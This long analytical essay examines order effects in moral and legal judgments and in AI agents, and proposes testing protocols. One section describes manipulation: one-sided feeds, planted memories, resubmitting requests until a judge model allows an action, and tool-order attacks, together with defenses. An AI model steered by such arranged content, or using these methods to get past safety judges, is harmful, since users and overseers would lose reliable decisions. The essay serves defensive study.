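The resignation letter could be one scenario in this experiment. Testers would place the two notes about past regrets among several neutral ones, using all four combinations of date and position from the first table. At this stage they would insert the notes directly, without summarizing or retrieval, so that every version contained the same facts. They would also run the scenario with each note alone, to confirm that the note affects the choice, and with all dates removed. In each run, the agent would either write the letter at once or discuss the decision first.

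The next stage would run the original conversations through a working memory system in both orders and record which notes survived and reached the prompt. If the choice changed only when a note went missing, the cause would be storage. If it changed with both notes intact, the cause would be their wording or order, and testers could tell which by keeping the wording the same and changing the order.

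Testers also need a case in which the agent should favor the newer memory. For example, the user might say in June that they no longer regret quitting in anger. The agent should then give the March note little weight, regardless of which memory appears first in the prompt. Without this comparison, a tester could mistake sensible updating for a recency bias.

Memories of past conduct would need extra care because a strong influence from the latest deed could push the choice in either direction. In people, a good deed can encourage more good behavior or make a person feel entitled to act selfishly, and wrongdoing can lead people to make amends. La Cava and Tagarelli mostly found consistency after good deeds, but Ministral 8B became somewhat more likely to choose the moral option after bad ones. Testers would therefore have to learn the direction of the effect from the runs with a single memory.

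If position matters most, as the architectural view suggests, swapping the two notes in the prompt should change the agent's choice even when their dates stay the same. If the agent favors newer information wherever it appears, swapping the dates should have the larger effect. On the accumulated-content view, adding another old note that supports one side should matter more than either swap.

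## Is a judgment that depends on order a mistaken one?

An agent acts sensibly when it gives little weight to a note from March because the user took it back in June, even though its choice depends on which remark came later. Grok's verdicts on the squirrel and the bake sale are harder to defend, because the two acts were the same in either order.

The argument that order dependence is a mistake starts from cases like Grok's. Suppose an agent hears the same reasons in two orders and reaches opposite verdicts on the same act. At most one verdict is correct. Only the order changed, and the order in which someone lists the facts doesn't make an act right or wrong. Something irrelevant therefore helped produce at least one of the verdicts. The other may be correct, but the agent reached it partly by luck.

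Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, examines the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's version of this argument. He argues that moral intuitions are unreliable wherever wording or order can change them, and that people who ought to know this need independent support for their intuitions before they are justified in holding them. This conclusion concerns how well founded a judgment is and does not show which of the two verdicts is false.

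### Why order cancels out under Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule supports the argument, at least for beliefs about facts. Suppose an agent estimates whether the user who asked for a resignation letter will still want to resign next week, and starts with even odds. Insistence is three times as likely from a user who will still want to resign as from one who won't, so it multiplies the odds by 3. A bad day at work is half as likely for such a user, so it multiplies the odds by ½.

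| Order | Start | After the first item | After the second item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insistence, then bad day | 1:1 (50%) | 3:1 (75%) | 3:2 (60%) |
| Bad day, then insistence | 1:1 (50%) | 1:2 (33%) | 3:2 (60%) |

Suppose an agent starts at 50% and uses Bayes' rule to update on two independent pieces of evidence, one with a likelihood ratio of 3 and the other ½. It ends at 60% in either order, because 3 × ½ equals ½ × 3. But in the belief-adjustment model, the order of two conflicting items changes the final belief.

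The result also holds when the items overlap. A bad day might explain the insistence, in which case the agent has to ask how likely the insistence is from someone who has had a bad day. For two items A and B and a hypothesis H,

P(A and B | H) = P(A | H) × P(B | A, H) = P(B | H) × P(A | B, H),

so the combined evidence has the same force whichever item comes first. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, notes that research on how people update over time has mostly tested this one implication of Bayes' rule.

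A judgment can reasonably depend on order when the order is itself evidence. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (Horne and Livengood, 2017) discusses a child who sees her mother laugh and then scowl. A scowl followed by a laugh would mean something else, so a child who saw that would have different evidence.

Another apparent exception is Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating on uncertain evidence. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the user will regret resigning at 20% if they have another job offer and 60% if they don't. A remark that leaves the agent 90% sure of an offer gives a 24% chance of regret (0.9 × 20% + 0.1 × 60%). If a later remark leaves it only 50% sure, the chance rises to 40%. If the two updates are swapped, the chance ends at 24%, so the last update seems to determine the result.

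But "leaves the agent 50% sure" describes a result, not a piece of evidence. A remark that can lower an agent's confidence from 90% to 50% would lower it to 10% if the agent started at 50% and heard that remark first. The other remark would then raise it back to 50%, and the chance of regret would be 40% in both orders.

If an agent's values stay fixed and its beliefs don't depend on order, its choices shouldn't either. But Bayes' rule doesn't require values to stay fixed while someone thinks about a series of moral cases.

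### Judging one moral case after another

The human evidence that philosophers debate comes mostly from people who judged several dilemmas in a row. Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996), in *Influence of wording and framing effects on moral intuitions*, presented three series of dilemmas in opposite orders. One series included the switch case, which asks about diverting a runaway trolley. The other two dilemmas in that series asked about saving five patients by killing a healthy person, either with a brain scan or by removing organs. On a scale from −5 to +5, average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when that dilemma came first and 1.5 when it came last. Agreement with the other two acts hardly changed.

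These averages come from *Order Effects in Moral Judgments* (Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel, 2012), which reanalyzed about 60 people's ratings by comparing each dilemma separately. Petrinovich and O'Neill themselves reported an order effect only for the series made up entirely of trolley cases, and wrote that such effects were neither always large nor always present.

Other experiments compare the switch case with the footbridge case, which involves pushing someone to their death. In a 2008 study by Lanteri and others, 94% of people found diverting the trolley acceptable when they judged it first, and 78% when they had just judged the footbridge case. Approval of pushing was 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Wiegmann and colleagues argue that, in general, a verdict changes only if people normally approve of the act and have just judged another act to be wrong. Their own experiment largely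 confirmed this.

People were almost evenly split on pushing and nearly unanimous on diverting, yet their verdict on diverting was the one that changed. This suggests the asymmetry is not just a matter of close calls being easier to move. People can be evenly split even when each of them is quite sure.

Training in philosophy does not seem to reduce order effects. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, estimated that order shifted that study's judgments of the switch case by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

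Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed their follow-up, *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015), to maximize the chance that expertise would reduce order effects. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each person rated the switch case and either the footbridge case or a version in which a lever drops the victim through a trapdoor. Changing the order shifted the average rating of diverting the trolley by a full point, from slightly good to slightly bad, and the rating of pushing by 0.3.

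Order affected philosophers no less than it affected other academics, even when the philosophers claimed expertise on the trolley problem or a stable opinion about it. The researchers also told half of all participants to consider other versions of each case and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long to answer, but order affected them just as much.

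### Case order in legal decisions

Law offers a harder test, because courts are supposed to decide cases consistently. Troop and Lagnado (2025), in *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making*, ran five studies with 1,023 people, nearly all of them without legal training. In the first, 199 people acted as judges and ruled on whether a hospital could let a patient end his life on its premises so that his organs could save two others. The patient had multiple sclerosis in one case and depression in the other. Participants granted the request in the multiple sclerosis case 62% of the time when they heard that case first, but 39% of the time when they heard it after the depression case.

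The second study used two shipwreck cases. In one, a captain and his mate secretly agreed to kill and eat the apprentice. In the other, all three sailors drew lots, the captain lost, and he let the others kill him. About 200 people acted as jurors and rated how reasonable it was for the survivors to argue that circumstances had forced them to kill.

The table shows average ratings from the 2015 study of philosophers and other academics and from the two legal studies.

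| Case and scale | Judged first | Judged second |
|---|---|---|
| Diverting the trolley (badness, 1–7) | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Pushing someone off the footbridge (badness, 1–7) | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Patient with multiple sclerosis (acceptability, 0–100) | 57.9 | 43.4 |
| Patient with depression (acceptability, 0–100) | 32.8 | 27.2 |
| Apprentice killed in secret (reasonableness, 0–100) | 51.5 | 36.2 |
| Captain killed after drawing lots (reasonableness, 0–100) | 69.3 | 64.4 |

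In each pair, the verdict on one case moved much more than the verdict on the other, but the shipwreck verdicts moved apart. Killing the apprentice looked worse after the more acceptable case, whereas diverting the trolley had looked worse after a less acceptable one. The shipwreck result also conflicts with the pattern that Wiegmann and colleagues proposed, because people tended to approve of the preceding case.

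### Whether the first case teaches something

Horne and Livengood object that most of these experiments compare people who have different information. Someone who judges the switch case first has not yet read about the footbridge, while someone who judges it second has. Horne and Livengood call the resulting differences "updating effects" and reserve "genuine ordering effects" for differences that remain when people answer after seeing everything.

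An updating effect can be reasonable. A person may approve of diverting the trolley because one person dies instead of five. After considering the footbridge case, they may decide that saving more lives does not justify every means, and apply this principle to the switch case too. Horne and Livengood cite an experiment in which people rated a moral belief, judged a case about killing one patient to save five, and rated the belief again. This one counterexample produced a stable change in the belief.

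They also argue that a rule against trusting any judgment that order can affect would exclude too much, since order also affects perception, memory, testimony and careful reasoning. This is a good reason to reject the rule in its simplest form, but some order effects are still harmful, and a large and common effect threatens a judgment more than a small or rare one.

The asymmetry gives the learning account some support. Considering the footbridge case can teach something about the switch case even if the reverse isn't true, whereas a simple wish to look consistent should pull the second verdict toward the first in either order. The shipwreck results are even harder to explain by a wish for consistency.

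But the learning account fits the philosophers poorly, because 77% of them already knew the trolley problem and the principle it usually illustrates. A person who has taught both cases for years is unlikely to learn much from reading them again.

Troop and Lagnado tested the learning account more directly by stating the likely lesson of the captain's case, that the sailors could have chosen a victim fairly. In their third study, 71% of people who judged only the apprentice's case convicted the killers, compared with 92% of those who judged the captain's case first. When a prosecutor instead pointed out that the sailors could have drawn lots, 75% convicted, which is not a clear change from 71%.

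In the fifth study, the prosecutor told the true story of the whaling ship *Essex*, whose survivors did draw lots. Asked later what the killers could have done differently, 37% of people who heard the story mentioned a fairer way of choosing, compared with 9% of those who had not. Convictions rose only from 63% to 68%, which could be chance. The most obvious lesson, that the killers could have chosen more fairly, therefore does not explain the effect, though deciding a case may teach more than hearing its moral, or people may have drawn some other lesson from the case.

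Some philosophers treat order effects in trolley cases as evidence that people reason their way to treating like cases alike. Rehren and Blunden reply that no experiment has shown this and that other explanations fit the same results. For instance, people may carry over the causal structure of the first case when they think about the second.

A better test of learning is whether people reach the same verdicts once they have seen every case. If people learn something about the switch case from the footbridge case, those who judged the switch first should want to revise their verdict afterward. The studies of philosophers came close to this test because participants judged the doctrine of double effect at the end, which holds that killing someone as a means is worse than killing someone as a side effect. In 2012, 62% of philosophers who judged the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared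 with 46% of those who saw the reverse order. In 2015 the figures were 59% and 62%, so the effect did not replicate, although few philosophers in the later study answered under the original conditions. The evidence for order effects is therefore much stronger for verdicts on individual cases than for principles endorsed at the end.

### How many judgments survive

Demaree-Cotton replies to Sinnott-Armstrong that most moral judgments would stay the same if the cases came in a different order. One example is an experiment by Haidt and Baron in which people judged a man who lies about a defect in the car he is selling, in one version to a stranger and in the other to a friend. When the stranger version came first, 88% of people rated lying to the friend as worse, compared with 66% when the friend version came first. From the difference, Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that a randomly chosen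 person would have judged differently in the other order.

A person whose verdict depends on order still gives the right verdict in one of the two orders. If half of people see each order, a 22% chance that order changes a verdict therefore adds only about 11 percentage points of error. By comparison, Sinnott-Armstrong's own example of a belief too unreliable to be justified has a 45% chance of being false.

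The weakness of this reply is that a difference between two groups gives only the minimum share of people who would change their ruling, because changes in opposite directions cancel out, as they do in a first-pick share. In the multiple sclerosis case, approval rates of 62% and 39% could mean that anywhere from 24% to 99% of people would change their ruling. The upper end is implausible, but the averages cannot rule it out. *Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) therefore tested the same people under both conditions, and its results strengthened the case against the reliability of some moral judgments.

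Stable verdicts may also hide changes in how strongly people hold them, which *Reliable but not home free?* (2016) presents as a separate problem. A person whose approval of an act weakens from firm to mild gives the same yes-or-no answer but may be more willing to change it when given another consideration.

The asymmetry further limits the reply. Verdicts on pushing someone off the footbridge are fairly stable when the cases are reordered, but verdicts on the switch often change, so an average over both makes the switch verdicts look more stable than they are. Stability also doesn't show that a verdict is correct, since a prejudice can be completely stable.

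### When order carries information

People often put their most important reason first, so a listener who gives it more weight may be understanding them correctly. But a later instruction or an updated preference normally replaces the earlier one.

This defense does not apply to the trolley results, because the experimenters chose the order at random. Participants might still have assumed that the order meant something, but that would not obviously explain why seeing the footbridge case first changed verdicts on the switch case so much more than the reverse.

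Precedent is a legitimate reason for order to matter. Courts follow earlier decisions, even when a later judge would have decided differently, so that people can predict how the law will treat them. But as Troop and Lagnado point out, precedent can also amplify an accident, because later courts may repeat a ruling that depended on which case happened to arrive first. A later judge can be right to follow such a ruling even if the first judge reached it badly.

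### When reflection ends in different places

If an earlier case can properly change a later verdict, a longer series of cases can properly change a person's values. Suppose two people start with the same views and want to treat like cases alike. One considers the footbridge case first, concludes that nobody may kill one person to save five, and so also condemns diverting the trolley in the switch case. The other considers the switch case first and approves of diverting the trolley, then rejects pushing someone off the footbridge and adopts the doctrine of double effect to explain the difference. Both positions are consistent, and each person can defend every step.

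The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's 2021 essay *On the Limits of Idealized Values* examines idealizing subjectivism, a view that this kind of path dependence threatens. On this view, what a person should value depends on what an idealized version of them would value, such as a version who knew all the relevant facts and had reflected on them fully. This allows a person's present values to be wrong without assuming moral facts that are independent of anyone's attitudes.

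The many ways to idealize a person may lead to different values. Someone who hears the case for tradition before the case for reform could end up more conservative than if they had heard the case for reform first, even if they eventually hear everything either way. Carlsmith also raises a problem of circularity, since choosing between procedures seems to require the values that the procedure was supposed to provide.

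Someone who believes in independent moral facts can conclude from the difference that at least one end point is wrong, but not which one. An idealizing subjectivist needs a reason to prefer one path before concluding even that. They could give authority only to the values that all reasonable paths share, but these may be too few to settle a hard case. Carlsmith concludes that people can choose how much authority to give idealization procedures, and that their hypothetical selves cannot make this choice for them.

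An agent acting for someone else has less freedom to choose. A user who delegates a task has not agreed to whatever values the agent reaches after considering cases in the order they happened to arrive. Even if the agent could defend every step, it would need a further reason to impose the result on the user.

### A test for an agent's verdicts

These arguments suggest a practical test. The tester asks whether the agent can learn anything relevant from the order, such as which instruction is current. If so, the tester states that fact in words and shuffles the material, and the right verdict should then be the same in every order. If not, the tester gives the agent all the cases together, along with any principle it drew from them, and lets it revise its earlier verdicts. If the agent really learned something, its revised verdicts should agree across orders.

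Suppose an agent decides on applications to a charity's hardship fund. One applicant gambled away their savings, and another left a job to care for a sick parent. If the caregiver applies first, the agent approves the application and then refuses the gambler. If the gambler applies first, the agent refuses on the grounds that the fund should not cover losses people bring on themselves, and then refuses the caregiver for the same reason.

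The applications arrived in no meaningful order, so the order cannot justify the difference between the two decisions. A new rule could have, if the charity had sent one after the first decision. The tester therefore shows the agent both applications and the principle, in both orders, and asks it to reconsider. The tester should repeat this several times in each order to rule out chance.

| Final verdict on the caregiver | What it suggests | What to do |
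|---|---|---|
| Refused in both orders | The agent accepts the principle after reflection | Ask the charity whether it accepts the principle too |
| Approved in both orders | The gambling case had influenced the verdict without good reason | Approve the caregiver |
| Still depends on the order | The agent has no settled view | Leave the decision to the charity |

The agent may reach the same decision in every order and still be applying a bad principle, so the charity should review the principle before the agent uses it to refuse anyone. If the charity also wants the agent to follow its own past decisions, so that applicants know what to expect, it should check the first decision of each kind with particular care, because later decisions will follow it.

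## Can someone steer an agent by arranging what it reads?

The applications to the charity's hardship fund arrived in no meaningful order, but someone who wanted the agent to refuse the caregiver could make sure it read the gambler's application first. Both applications would be genuine and neither would contain instructions to the agent, so a filter for false claims or hidden instructions would flag neither.

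Reordering what an agent reads can steer it only if the agent shows an order effect. Someone could also steer it by selection, such as passing on ten genuine applications from gamblers and holding back those from caregivers, or by planting material, such as a forged application or a false note in the agent's memory. Selection and planting change the content, so they can influence even an agent that shows no order effect. Published demonstrations often mix these methods, which makes it hard to tell how much reordering contributes.

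### One-sided feeds

*Adversarial Feeds Steer LLM Agent Decisions Against Their Defaults* (Usman, 2026) tested whether a social media feed could change an agent's later decision. In the main experiment, only the feed differed between conditions. The agent read ten batches of five posts about remote work and reacted to each post. It then advised a chief executive on whether to choose full-time office work, a hybrid arrangement or a remote-first policy.

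Llama 3.2 3B recommended the remote-first policy in all 20 runs when its feed contained mixed opinions, but in only 10 of 20 when every post argued for a return to the office. Two small Qwen models hardly changed their answers. The table covers three other decisions, also with 20 runs per condition, and shows how often two models chose the option that the one-sided feed supported.

| Decision | Model | Mixed feed | One-sided feed |
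|---|---|---|---|
| Introduce a universal basic income | Llama 3.2 3B | 5% | 100% |
| | Gemma 4 e4b | 0% | 95% |
| Remove an approval step before software goes live | Llama 3.2 3B | 55% | 100% |
| | Gemma 4 e4b | 0% | 75% |
| Relax security controls on access | Llama 3.2 3B | 15% | 100% |
| | Gemma 4 e4b | 0% | 0% |

These large effects came from changing the content of the feed, not its order. The posts came from a pool that another model had written to argue for one side, so the experiment came close to planting.

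A retitled revision from October 2026 measured the effects of order and selection separately. Reordering the same 50 posts moved the average recommendation by 0.06 points on a scale where neighboring options are one point apart. Chance could explain a shift that small. Selecting posts from one side moved one model's recommendations by 0.68 points. Agents running on GPT-5.6 showed no significant shift in any of 18 tests of one-sided evidence, so the large effects on small open models may not carry over to the strongest ones.

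Other experiments found that content mattered more than order. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), models that read only a misleading document answered one set of health questions correctly 1.7% of the time. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39% when it came first and 45% when it came second, and the margins of error overlapped. *Reading Too Much into Context* (2026) reports that eight models each usually chose the more cautious action or the less cautious one depending on which way the material they had read beforehand leaned.

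### Where reordering alone has an effect

Order matters more when an agent picks from a list. Zhang, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Ranked by Position*, trained eight small open models to rank 25 films, books or fashion items for a user. They chose a target item that the user had no record of liking, tried 50 random orders of the same list, and kept the order in which the target ranked highest. With Llama 3.2 3B, reordering lifted 12% of the target films into the top five from a lower average rank. For books, the figure was 43% to 57% across the eight models. The models had weaker evidence about what a user would like in books than in films, which fits Temkit's finding that shifts are larger on uncertain items.

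Shopping agents also strongly favor products in certain positions on the page. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) gave three models from 2025 a page of eight products in two rows of four, and shuffled the products between trials. All three favored the top row, but GPT-4.1 preferred the left column, Claude Sonnet 4 the two middle columns and Gemini 2.5 Flash the right side. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude about five times as likely to buy it. If a product moved to the top row, its seller could roughly double the price without making Claude or GPT-4.1 less likely to choose it than before the move.

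Deciding whether an agent may act on someone's behalf is closer to a value judgment than choosing a stapler is. In *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, Bounite and Iklassov (2026) had seven models judge 98 actions that agents had proposed. Each judge read a file with a policy, a conversation and the proposed action, then allowed the action, blocked it or referred it to the user.

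Changing only the order of the parts of the file changed six judges' decisions on 17% to 91% of the proposals. The steadiest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, changed its decision on 7%, although it saw fewer orders. Repeating the same order rarely changed a decision. When one of the other six judges did not allow an action in the standard order, it allowed the action in at least one other order 71% to 86% of the time. Whoever submits the request usually assembles the file, so they could choose the order that suits them.

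These results are consistent with the feed experiment. A product or policy appears in one place, so reordering can move it from a good position to a bad one. In a feed of 50 posts, each side's argument appears many times, so no single position is likely to matter much.

### Question order in voting advice

Voting advice applications allow a direct comparison of reordering and selection, although their users are people, not AI agents. *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (Berdoz, Brunner et al., 2025) analyzed Smartvote, a Swiss website that asks voters up to 75 questions and ranks candidates by how closely their answers match the voter's. About a fifth of eligible voters used it before the 2023 national election.

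The matching formula doesn't depend on question order, but voters skip later questions more often. About 96% answer the first question and 87% the last. The platform could help a party by starting with the questions that favor it, because more voters would answer them.

Berdoz and colleagues estimated the effect using data from voters who had answered every question. They reordered the questions to suit each party in turn and deleted answers at random to match the usual drop-off. Reordering raised a party's visibility, meaning its share of the top recommendations, by at most 6%, which would take a party from 10% of the recommendations to 10.6%. Choosing which questions to ask could raise visibility by as much as 261%, which would take the same party to about 36%.

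The simulation covers only skipped questions. An early question might also change how people answer a later one, as the trolley experiments suggest, so the true effect of question order could be larger than 6%.

### What control over order is worth

Suppose someone controls only the order in the first section's example of 100 dilemmas. They favor one option in each dilemma, and the model's stable choices agree with them half the time. The table shows in how many dilemmas each of the three invented models would choose the option they favor.

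| | Random order | Favored option always first | Better order for each dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 50 | 50 | 70 |

Someone who always puts their preferred option first gains only the amount by which the first-pick share exceeds one half. Someone who can test both orders of every dilemma and submit the better one gains half the flip rate. Neither can change a choice that is the same in both orders. Model C has no overall lean toward either position, so always putting an option first gains nothing on average, but someone who can test both orders can manipulate it as easily as model A.

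Reordering items without knowing which position a model favors is unreliable, because the favored position differs between models. Allouah and colleagues found that when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. A seller who had secured a place in the bottom row would have lost the advantage. Trying many orders and keeping the best is more dangerous. In the film test by Zhang and colleagues, a single random order promoted 2.3% of the targets, compared with 12% for the best of 50.

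In many experiments, order mostly changes the verdict in close cases, which limits the harm. Models that judge proposed actions are a partial exception. Two of the steadier judges allowed every order-sensitive proposal in one order and blocked it in another. Bounite and Iklassov conclude that these cases were not just borderline. The judges could still have been nearly undecided, since a model that seldom refers a case to the user may switch directly between allowing and blocking. Either way, nobody could tell from the verdict alone that a different order might have changed it.

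### Planted memories

Companies already try to plant memories in AI assistants, and this tactic does not depend on an order effect. Over 60 days, security researchers at Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct attempts by 31 companies to make assistants remember the companies as trusted sources or recommend their products. The companies were all real businesses, from more than a dozen industries including health and finance. A planted memory could affect advice weeks later, when the user no longer remembers the page it came from.

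Microsoft counted attempts, whether or not they succeeded. How well they worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviors that people had reported in its own assistant. An assistant without a planted memory can still pick up planted content from the web. *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) shows that fictitious content in search results can change how models rank a list of options.

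### Defenses and their costs

The easiest defense, telling the model to ignore order, barely works. Zhang and colleagues tried five such instructions, and the share of films they could promote stayed between 12% and 13%. A similar instruction did little to protect the shopping agents.

Shuffling the material before the agent reads it takes almost no effort and stops the sender from controlling the order. It suits voting advice well because Smartvote's formula gives the same result for the same answers in any order. But an unlucky shuffle can still decide an individual case, and when a later instruction replaces an earlier one, shuffling would destroy the information about which came last.

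The new order also has to be unpredictable. In a security test that Bounite and Iklassov examined, sorting an agent's tools by name always put the attacker's tool first. Attacks on Llama 3.1 8B then succeeded 193 times out of 400, compared with 118 when the list was in reverse order.

Reshuffling the order for each request gives anyone who can resubmit a request more chances to get it approved. If a judge would allow an action in 20% of orders, ten attempts would give an 89% chance of at least one approval. Bounite and Iklassov calculate the order from a secret key and the content of the request, so an identical request always gets the same order. Rewording the request could still produce a new one.

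Judging a case under several orders makes the decision depend less on any one order. When Bounite and Iklassov used three secret orders and required the decisions to agree, the share of proposals with contradictory decisions fell from 3–47%, depending on the judge, to 0–2%. An action that a judge allows in 20% of orders would pass all three only 0.8% of the time. The method takes three model calls instead of one, and it left between 5% and 65% of proposals without a decision, which the system had to refuse or refer to a person.

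For rankings, Zhang and colleagues estimate that averaging over 20 orders almost eliminates the problem but takes 20 times as much computation. Training a model to give the same ranking regardless of input order avoids the repeated calls. This training cut the share of promoted films from 12% to 0.7%, but the rankings became less accurate.

Varying the order doesn't help against selection or planting, because every order contains the same material. An operator can add material from the other side, but this too has mixed results. In Usman's original experiment, a feed with two posts favoring office work and three ordinary posts in each batch brought Llama's remote-first recommendations back to 95%, while Gemma still recommended the hybrid option every time. Someone also has to decide what counts as a balanced selection.

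Recording where each memory came from is more useful against planted memories. The system could refuse to store a web page's claims as the user's own wishes, and the user could find and delete entries they don't recognize. The software has to keep this record whenever it merges or rewrites an entry, and a system with strict rules would discard useful facts from outside sources. Even a memory with an accurate record of its source can be unsafe, because agents' own notes about harmless chores can make them careless later.

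Warning a model about a doubtful source may not stop the model from relying on it. A warning that the feed might be manipulative raised Llama's remote-first recommendations from 50% to 85% in Usman's original experiment. In the October version, a similar warning about a set of documents reduced the average shift from 1.02 to 0.84 points in OLMo 3 and made almost no difference in six other open models.

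Human review can catch what these methods miss, but it is slow and expensive, so an operator has to choose which decisions to send to a reviewer. Picking those where the model's judgment changes with the order works better than relying on the model to ask for help. Of the 98 proposed actions, a reviewer would then see about five from the steadiest judge and about 64 from the least steady.

Reviewers are also susceptible to order effects, so two of them could read the same case in opposite orders. They also need to see more than the agent did. A reviewer at the charity who reads only the applications the agent received cannot know that someone held back the ones from the caregivers.

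## How should an agent's values be tested when order matters?

To have people review the decisions that change with order, an operator first has to identify those decisions. The usual test of a model's values cannot identify them, because it presents each question in only one order, at the start of a fresh session.

Testing an agent with only one form of a question can still reveal a problem. If the agent hands over an employee's private messages in that form, it is capable of doing so, even if it behaves differently in other forms. One form is also enough if the agent will only ever meet the question that way, for example because its software always lists the cautious option first. But a good result proves less than a bad one. An agent that picks the cautious option when it comes first may care about caution or may just favor the first position, and it may choose differently after forty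 other requests. Repeating the same prompt will not settle this. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the same letter in all 20 runs of each order.

### A protocol for one question

In the dilemma about the hereditary disease, for example, an agent that drafts the doctor's letters has to recommend whether to write to the patient's sister. The arguments for telling her are early testing (A) and her plans to have children (B), and the arguments for silence are the doctor's promise (C) and the trust of other patients (D).

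1. Permute the options. "Tell her" comes first in half of the runs and "keep silent" in the other half. The labels 1 and 2 need a separate swap. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cite evidence that models often favor a particular label more than a place in the list. Two orders and two labelings make four layouts.
2. Permute the arguments. Their wording has to work in all 24 orders, so words such as "however" and "also" have to go.
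3. Vary the context. The agent meets the question in a fresh session, after 20 routine requests, or after 20 requests that include other confidentiality cases.
4. Vary the memory. The store is empty, holds a note about a patient whom a broken promise harmed, holds a note about a relative whom silence harmed, or holds both notes in either order. This makes five states.
5. Repeat every version, here 20 times, with the settings the agent will have in use. Setting the temperature to 0 does not make repeats unnecessary. In a test that Didenko and colleagues cite, a large open model gave 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs at that setting.

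Refusals and requests for human help should count as answers of their own, because order can change how often they occur, as it did with o3 on the footbridge dilemma.

### How many runs it takes

Crossing everything with everything takes 28,800 runs for this one question. The table shows how a partial design cuts the number.

| Design | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Everything crossed | 4 layouts × 24 argument orders × 3 contexts × 5 memory states × 20 | 28,800 |
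| Four argument orders | 4 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 20 | 4,800 |
| Layouts spread over the 20 repeats | 4 × 3 × 5 × 20 | 1,200 |
| Context and memory varied separately | 4 × 7 × 20 | 560 |

The four argument orders in the second row are ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Each argument appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others exactly once. Rotating ABCD also gives four orders and balances the positions, but B directly follows A in three of them and never directly precedes it. If B sounds different after A, as Asch's account of his adjectives would suggest, the rotation would not separate that effect from the effect of position.

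In the third row, each combination still gets 20 runs, but the tester does five in each of the four layouts. Varying the layout is usually a better use of money than repeating the same one. Didenko and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 compared pairs of answers. Its verdicts agreed with human ratings 60.9% of the time with six runs in one order, and 62.5% of the time when the six runs were split between both orders, at the same cost. The gain is small, but splitting the runs also lets the tester detect an order bias, which is impossible with six runs in one order.

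In the last row, the tester varies the context only when the memory is empty, and the memory only in a fresh session. This reduces the number of combinations from 15 to seven, but the tester can't tell whether a note in memory matters more after a long session.

A design this small can reliably detect only large effects. Two of the four argument orders end with an argument for silence and two with an argument for telling, so each side of that comparison has 280 runs. When choices are close to evenly split, that gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 12 percentage points. Each memory state gets only 80 runs, so a difference between two states would have to be about 22 points to have the same chance of being detected. The 560 runs are best used as a screen, with further runs wherever the choices seem to shift.

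The savings should go into more questions. Fifty dilemmas at 560 runs each take 28,000 runs, slightly fewer than the full design needs for one, and one dilemma says little about an agent's values in general. The tester must not then treat the results as 28,000 independent answers, because answers to the same dilemma resemble each other. Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect,

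1 + ρ × (n − 1),

where n is the number of answers per dilemma and ρ is the correlation between them. With n = 560 and ρ = 0.5, the design effect is about 280, so the 28,000 answers carry as much information as 100 independent ones. The simplest safeguard is to calculate one average per dilemma and base the margin of error on the 50 averages.

### Questions asked in sequence

Testers often put many questions to a model in one conversation, which saves money and imitates a study with human participants. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* did this with its healthcare cases, in which two patients needed the same treatment and one had a harmful habit such as smoking. A single chat covered every version of the case, with several questions about each. To check the format, the researchers then asked each question again in its own chat.

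The answers differed significantly in 72% of the 130 comparisons between the two formats. Many of the differences were small, but with 80 to 240 answers in each cell, even a small difference could be significant. Ratings moved by an average of 0.44 points on a five-point scale and 0.56 on a seven-point scale. The overall conclusion held in both formats. Models considered patients responsible for their habits but usually allocated the treatment at random, whereas 68% of people gave it to the patient without the habit.

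The paper's conclusion that the long chat did not inflate its main patterns is too strong. Random allocation is one of those patterns, and its share was 83% in the long chat and 64% when each question was asked alone. Either figure is enough to show whether models differ from people, but the 19-point gap matters to a hospital that wants to know how often a model would decline to choose between patients. The comparison also can't show what caused the gap, because asking each question alone removes both the earlier questions about the same patient and all the earlier patients. A third format, with one patient per chat, would separate their effects.

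Changing only the order of the questions gives a cleaner test. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, told GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman, one a pilot and the other a flight attendant. The models estimated the chance that the man was the pilot, learned that one of the two had spoken to air traffic control, and estimated again who was the pilot. Either before or after these steps, they also estimated how often pilots and flight attendants speak to air traffic control (the likelihoods in Bayes' rule). The table shows the median estimates, with human results from an earlier study.

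| | Likelihoods first | Likelihoods last |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, initial estimate | 95% | 80% |
| GPT-4o, updated estimate | 100% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, initial estimate | 93% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, updated estimate | 100% | 95% |
| People, initial estimate | 80% | 80% |
| People, updated estimate | 90% | 90% |

Order affected the models' answers but had no clear effect on people's. But in a similar task about a doctor and a nurse, order also affected people's updated estimates, though less than the models'. Both models are from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

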